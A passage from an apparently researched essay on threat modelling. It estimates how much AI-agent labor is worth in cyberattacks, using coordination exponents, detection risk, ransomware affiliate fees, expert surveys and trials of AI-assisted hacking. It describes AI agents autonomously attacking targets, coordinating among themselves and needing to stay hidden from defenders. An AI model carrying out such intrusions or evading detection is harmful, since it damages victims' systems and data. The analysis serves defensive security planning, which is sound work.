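JPCERT/CC and the FBI have no products to sell, but they count servers, victims and methods of attack rather than hours. Ken Sajo, an analyst at JPCERT/CC, thinks AI-driven attacks are at an early stage and expects more sophisticated ones. The published cases are also somewhat out of date by the time they appear, because the novice's agents ran on models that their developers had already replaced and investigators need weeks or months to analyze what they find. Estimating what attackers can do with the newest models requires extrapolating from these cases or relying on tests.

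## How could the missing costs be priced, and what would that change?

None of the known intrusions gives a value for k, which compares the share of AI-credited hours that becomes usable attack work with the same share of a human team's hours. Analysts who want to correct an hour count have to estimate k some other way, with anything from a simple percentage to a controlled trial. Most of the data they would need doesn't exist yet.

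### Multipliers and exponents

The simplest correction is to subtract a fixed percentage of the hours. If a gang spends 30% of its paid time running itself, which is within the range guessed for Conti, its 4,800 staff hours include 3,360 hours of other work. For a better estimate, an analyst would need records of what each hour went into and whether anyone used the result. AI agents leave such records automatically, but gangs rarely do, and the few gang records that have leaked contain messages rather than hours.

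A fixed percentage loss is also the same for two agents as for two thousand. An exponent makes the percentage grow with the team, so that *N* agents do the work of *N*^α independent ones. With α at 0.7, 25 agents do the work of about 9.5, and each contributes 38% of what it would alone. The result is sensitive to α, since 25 agents do the work of 18 if α is 0.9 and of five if it is 0.5.

Using 38% as the value of k would be a mistake, because that figure accounts for the agents' coordination losses but not the people's. If ten people follow the same kind of curve with α at 0.9, they do the work of 7.9 people, or 79% each. Dividing 38% by 79% gives a k of 0.48.

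An attacker with enough money can make up for this loss by paying for more agents, but at an exponent of 0.7 he needs 99 agents to do the work of 25 independent ones.

Fitting an exponent requires testing teams of different sizes on the same job. The few tests that exist are small, and in one that tried up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. An exponent between 0 and 1 can't reproduce that result, because it implies that every extra agent helps.

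### Pricing the risk of getting caught

Losses from detection come all at once, so they fit an insurance calculation better than a percentage. Let *s* be the chance of staying hidden for long enough, *C* the credited hours, and *L* the hours needed to replace whatever a discovery destroys. Then

expected usable hours = s × C − (1 − s) × L

Suppose an operation is credited with 4,800 hours, has a 60% chance of staying hidden, and would require 1,000 hours to rebuild servers and tools if it is discovered. It is worth 2,880 − 400 = 2,480 hours. A state whose other operations depend on the same infrastructure might need 10,000 hours to replace it. The operation would then be worth 2,880 − 4,000 = −1,120 hours, so the state shouldn't start it. A criminal who would lose only rented servers would go ahead with the same noisy agents.

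Nobody has published the daily risk of discovery for AI agents facing real defenders, or the cost of rebuilding afterwards. The turnover of ransomware gangs is a weak clue. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* reports that 14 groups from the previous quarter disappeared and 21 new names appeared, leaving 71. If those figures are consistent, there were 64 groups in the previous quarter, and 22% vanished within three months. But gangs also vanish when they merge, change names or fall out with their partners. The number of gangs is uncertain too, since the security company Group-IB counted 79 active groups in the same quarter.

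An average also means little to a spy with a single target, who gets everything or nothing.

### When more labor stops helping

Economists describe how inputs turn into output with a production function. If labor and organization are complements, extra labor is worth little without the organization to use it. One such function, with labor *L* and organization *O* both starting at 1, is

output = 2 / (1/L + 1/O)

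If the organization stays the same, doubling the labor raises output by 33%. Ten times the labor gives 1.82 times the output, a hundred times gives 1.98 times, and no amount of labor can double the original output. Counting hours alone would put these last two increases at tenfold and a hundredfold. No single value of k can correct that, because the right value falls as the attacker adds agents.

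Under the same function, extra labor helps attackers more if they are already well organized. If *O* is 10 instead of 1, ten times the labor multiplies output by 5.5. An intelligence agency with plenty of infrastructure and too few exploit writers would gain far more from the same agents than a lone hacker.

Irregular similarly argues that AI changes the economics of an attack when it helps with the steps that hold attackers up, even if a person directs everything else. It adds that tests of full autonomy can hide progress on those steps. If Irregular is right, labor-hour estimates could be too low for attackers who lack only one kind of skilled labor.

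Smeets argues that military cyber forces need people, tools and organization together, which supports treating them as complements, but he doesn't give the numbers needed to fit the function. To get them, researchers would have to compare groups with similar organization and different amounts of labor. They would also have to decide how to measure organization, which AI may itself increase. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face appointed coordinators and divided the work without a human manager.

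### What ransomware affiliates pay for

Ransomware affiliates give up a cut of each ransom in return for software, servers and a negotiation site, which puts a price on some of the missing work. Flare's *Ransomware-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that LockBit kept 20%, while a newer program, The Gentlemen, advertised a 10% cut in May 2026. Hyflock, another newcomer, asks for 20% of an affiliate's first ransom and 15% of later ones. In 2023, Qilin, the busiest program of early 2026, took at least 20% of ransoms up to $3 million and as little as 15% of larger ones, according to SANS, a security training organization.

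With a 20% cut, the crew keeps $80 for every $20 it pays for services. If the crew and its service providers earn the same per hour, an affiliate crew's 4,800 hours depend on another 1,200 hours of other people's work. With a 10% cut, the other people's work comes to 533 hours.

Some programs also charge separately for different services. Sophos' *Ransomware Groups Evolve Affiliate Models* describes three offers from a program called Anubis. Affiliates keep 80% of the ransom in an ordinary ransomware attack and 60% when the extortion relies only on stolen data. They keep 50% when they have already broken in and want help turning that access into money.

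The last offer puts a price on the extortion work that the novice with 14 victims was missing. He could have had someone else do it for half of the proceeds. The advertisement doesn't show whether Anubis would have accepted him or how often its victims pay.

These prices are a poor guide to labor hours. Flare cites an average ransom demand of more than $1.5 million, and a 20% fee on $1.5 million is $300,000. At Conti's wages of about $11 an hour, that would pay for about 27,000 hours, more than five OC3 operations. Victims often pay less than the demand, but the fee clearly covers more than labor. It also pays for the program's reputation and the operators' risk, and the operators can sell the same software to many crews. Competition that cuts the fee from 20% to 10% doesn't halve the work involved.

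Affiliates also risk being cheated by the program. Group-IB describes programs that withheld payments or shut down and kept their affiliates' money. The founder of The Gentlemen left Qilin over an unpaid $48,000. Some gangs avoid affiliates. SafePay's developers carry out the attacks themselves and had made 384 attacks by the end of 2025. Cl0p, which doesn't openly recruit affiliates, made 541 that year. These gangs' coordination costs never appear as a market price, and neither do those of a state espionage team.

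### Asking experts, phase by phase

Experts can estimate costs that have no market price. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind recruited ten offensive security experts from Google to assess thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet, SolarWinds and NotPetya. For each phase of an attack, the experts gave a range for the number of days a typical Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI, and another for the cost of equipment and other expenses. They also estimated the minimum a sophisticated attacker would need, so that the results would not assume a repeat of the original attackers' mistakes.

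Each expert covered two attacks, and in total seven attacks had two estimates and six had one. The experts then reviewed each other's reasoning. Rodriguez and colleagues converted days into dollars at an annual salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's resources. The last column converts their averages back into hours at $250 an hour, assuming a 2,000-hour work year.

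| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits and malware | 9 | 36% | $206,700 | 827 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $44,800 | 179 |
| Acting on the goal, such as stealing data | 5 | 18% | $525,000 | 2,100 |
| The same, without SolarWinds | 4 | 11% | $16,500 | 66 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 | 77 |
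| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 | 63 |
| Controlling infected machines | 3 | 6% | $17,300 | 69 |
| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 | 33 |

Without SolarWinds, the phases add up to about 1,300 hours, little more than a quarter of an OC3 gang's 4,800. This is surprisingly low for a list that includes Stuxnet, which took five years to develop. The sum combines averages from different attacks, so it doesn't describe any real one. The survey also left out much of the work a payroll covers. The experts knew in advance what the attackers had done and what had worked, so they didn't have to count the time spent on dead ends. The survey also had no line for coordination, discipline or waiting.

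SolarWinds accounts for most of the average cost of its phase. If that average covers the five attacks in which the phase was a bottleneck, that phase of SolarWinds cost about $2.6 million, or roughly 10,000 hours of work. The 2023 model discussed earlier assumed 64,000 hours for the whole operation. Overhead could explain part of the difference, but both figures are guesses and cover different work.

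A future survey could add the missing lines and ask experts how many of a team's hours go into each. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine experts estimated the effects of AI in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which have to lie between 0 and 1. An analyst should therefore ask for the two shares behind k and divide them afterwards. The experts also disagreed more as the AI benchmark tasks they considered got harder, so survey answers would be least reliable for the most capable future systems.

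### What a trial of whole teams would take

A controlled trial could measure k without relying on anyone's judgment. The closest existing example, commissioned by AISI, is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which tested 157 people individually on hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

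The chatbots made little measurable difference to whether people completed any of the three full attack chains. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that the chatbots helped them get started more than they helped with later steps.

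Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither result was statistically significant. Using these figures to value AI labor would also mean comparing different people, those who finished with AI and those who finished without it. If AI let weaker participants finish, they probably lowered the AI group's average speed, and the true gain for any one person would be larger.

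Refusals cost the participants time too. Half of the people with AI met them, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

The trial was out of date within months. In a follow-up, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts and almost no supervision. But RAND didn't randomly assign people to work with or without the agents, so the follow-up didn't measure how much more a person achieves with them. One agent also used progress that a different model had left on the target, so a careful trial would have to reset every machine between attempts.

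Measuring coordination requires randomly assigning whole teams. The 157 participants would make only 15 teams of ten. If AI raised a team's chance of completing an operation from 20% to 50%, researchers would need about 39 teams in each group, or 780 people in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 4,800 hours per team, the trial would take 374,000 hours of work and cost nearly $19 million at an assumed $50 an hour. A trial with teams of three working for one week would take 9,360 hours and cost under $500,000, but nobody would have to maintain secrecy or discipline for months.

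Researchers would need to compare at least two groups: ordinary teams without AI, and one or two people directing many agents. A third group, ordinary teams with AI, would show whether agents work better when they replace team members or assist them. Researchers would have to record every paid or credited hour and check whether anyone used the result. They would also need active defenders, which RAND recommends for future tests, because otherwise the groups would face no consequences for being noticed.

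Competitions provide larger samples but weaker comparisons. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day contest with 36 challenges in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams were much more productive with agents, while less-skilled teams did worse. Teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so those that did may have differed in other ways.

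The contest also seems to contradict the trial, in which novices appeared to gain more. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Many teams intended to cooperate with an AI assistant but handed it entire tasks when under pressure. Experts gave it detailed technical prompts, while novices often asked repeatedly until they got an answer that might work. AI may therefore help novices most on tasks it can do with little direction, and experts most on harder ones. A team trial would have to record how participants used their agents, because participants may not stick to their assigned roles.

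### One operation, two goals

Until someone runs such a trial, any value of k depends on assumptions. The following example estimates what 4,800 AI-credited hours would be worth in two operations. In the first, criminals spend ten days inside a company's network before demanding a ransom. In the second, spies have to stay hidden for 90 days. Every number in this table is an assumption.

| Assumed input | Human team | AI, low | AI, middle | AI, high |
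|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hours left after coordination losses | 70% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Share of those hours whose results are correct and used | 60% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Daily risk of discovery | 0.5% | 3% | 1% | 0.5% |

Of the example's figures, only the 70% for human teams has some support, from Conti's staffing and the SaferAI-led time budget. The example also assumes that people and agents spend the same number of days in the network, that the daily risk stays constant, and that discovery makes all the work worthless.

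Multiplying the three shares gives the usable fraction of the hours. For espionage in the middle case, that fraction is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.99⁹⁰, or 17%, for AI and 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.995⁹⁰, or 27%, for the human team. Dividing the first by the second, before rounding, gives k = 0.64.

| Operation | Result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 10 days | k | 0.37 | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| Extortion, 10 days | equivalent staff hours | 1,770 | 4,560 | 8,230 |
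| Espionage, 90 days | k | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1.7 |
| Espionage, 90 days | equivalent staff hours | 230 | 3,050 | 8,230 |

In the middle case, the agents waste as much as people do and are twice as likely to attract attention on any given day. That added risk removes only 5% of the credited hours for the extortionists, but 36% for the spies. In the high case, the agents are no more noticeable than people, so the length of the operation doesn't affect the comparison.

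The low figure for espionage depends heavily on the assumption that discovery makes all the work worthless. In practice, spies keep whatever they copied before they were discovered. If the operation's value builds up evenly over the 90 days, k rises from 0.05 to 0.20 in the low case and from 0.64 to 0.82 in the middle case. The lower figures are right for a spy who needs a single file that can only be reached at the end.

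The assumptions about people matter just as much. If human teams used only 40% of the work left after coordination instead of 60%, every k in the table would rise by half, and even the middle case for espionage would be close to 1.

Most of these corrections would not change the attacker's level, because RAND's levels are far apart. The geometric midpoint between OC2 and OC3 is about 760 hours, so an attacker credited with 4,800 hours stays closer to OC3 unless k is below 0.16. Of the six values in the table, only the lowest one for espionage moves the attacker down to OC2. A rough estimate of k is therefore enough to find the nearest level, provided the attacker has the necessary abilities.

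### From hours to months

Forecasts are more sensitive to k than levels are. With a k of 0.25, an attacker needs four times as many credited hours to match the same human team. If the relevant AI capacity doubles every *D* months, he has to wait two more doublings. In general,

delay = D × log₂(1/k)

The table uses doubling times of four months and eight months. The first is close to the 4.2 months that Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites from METR, and the second is the older estimate from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

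| k | Example | Extra doublings | Delay if capacity doubles every 4 months | Delay if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | espionage, low | 4.3 | 17 months | 35 months |
| 0.25 | illustration | 2.0 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 0.37 | extortion, low | 1.4 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 0.64 | espionage, middle | 0.6 | 3 months | 5 months |
| 0.95 | extortion, middle | 0.1 | under 1 month | under 1 month |
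| 1.7 | both, high | −0.8 | 3 months earlier | 6 months earlier |

Raising the March 2026 forecast's target from a one-month to a six-month time horizon adds about 2.6 doublings, the same as a k of one-sixth. That delays the forecast by 10 months at the faster pace and 21 months at the slower one. In this example, the delay is longer than any correction for extortion produces, and only the low case for espionage produces a longer one.

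The pace of progress can outweigh both. In the same forecast, hacking requires 7.2 doublings. These would take 29 months less at four months per doubling than at eight, enough to cancel even a k of 0.05 at the faster pace.

The formula holds k constant and assumes that better models can make up for it. If an operation needs a larger volume of ordinary work, the attacker may not have to wait, because he can pay for four times as many agents today. If it needs longer connected tasks, more agents may not help, and the formula's delay is a reasonable first estimate. That estimate will be too long if newer models also waste less or become harder to notice, since k would then rise during the wait.

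The formula doesn't work when agents lack a required ability. If an operation requires an agent to stay hidden from competent defenders and no available agent can, k is zero and the formula gives an infinite delay. In reality, the attacker has to wait until agents gain that ability, no matter how many hours they can already supply. For example, if agents can supply enough hours in mid-2027 but only gain the ability to hide in 2030, a k of 0.25 moves the first date to early 2028, but the operation still has to wait until 2030.

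However, such a barrier can fall quickly, as it did for the harder challenges in RAND's trial. An attacker can also sometimes get around a barrier by hiring a person for the one step his agents can't do, or by giving Anubis half of the ransom. A forecaster should therefore list each required ability separately instead of including it in k, and ask whether the attacker could buy it.

### Leaving the costs out on purpose

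Since k is so uncertain, an analyst might deliberately leave it out and treat the plain hour count as the most an attacker could achieve. This matters most for organizations that have to choose a security level. In the 2024 RAND report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for protecting model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later did the same for the ideas behind AI systems and matched each level to one of the five OC levels. They call their framework "conditional rather than prescriptive" because it describes the protection likely to be needed against a given attacker. It leaves open which attackers to expect, which an hour count can help estimate.

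The main argument for leaving the costs out is that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. Preparing too early wastes some money and slows down staff, but a company that prepares too late may lose its model weights and can't get them back. If new defenses take two years to build, a correction that puts the threat eight months later doesn't justify waiting to start. The plain labor-hour count is also easy to check, while anyone who wants a lower estimate can propose a smaller k.

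But the plain count is too low whenever k is above 1, as in the high case of the example, so it isn't an upper bound. With k at 2.5, the maximum when people use 40% of their hours, a threat would arrive 5 to 11 months earlier than the plain count implies. The credited hours may also be too low, because AISI's token limit holds scores down. A cautious bound would require raising the count, which leaving out the costs doesn't do.

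Hidden safety margins also multiply. If the people who run the tests, write the threat model and set the security level each double the estimate to be safe, the result is eight times too high. That is equivalent to three doublings, or one to two years. The person who approves the budget can't correct for this unless each of them states a best estimate and a safety margin separately. The SaferAI-led study similarly publishes its figures so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, but it advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

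A count without these costs is also useless for choosing defenses. Honeypots and monitoring work mainly by wasting attackers' time or getting them caught. A threat model that ignores both effects will show no benefit from installing them, and a company that relied on it would spend its money elsewhere. Even a rough estimate of the costs is better than none for this purpose. Omitting them is reasonable for deciding when to start protecting something irreplaceable, as long as the analyst also allows for a k above 1.
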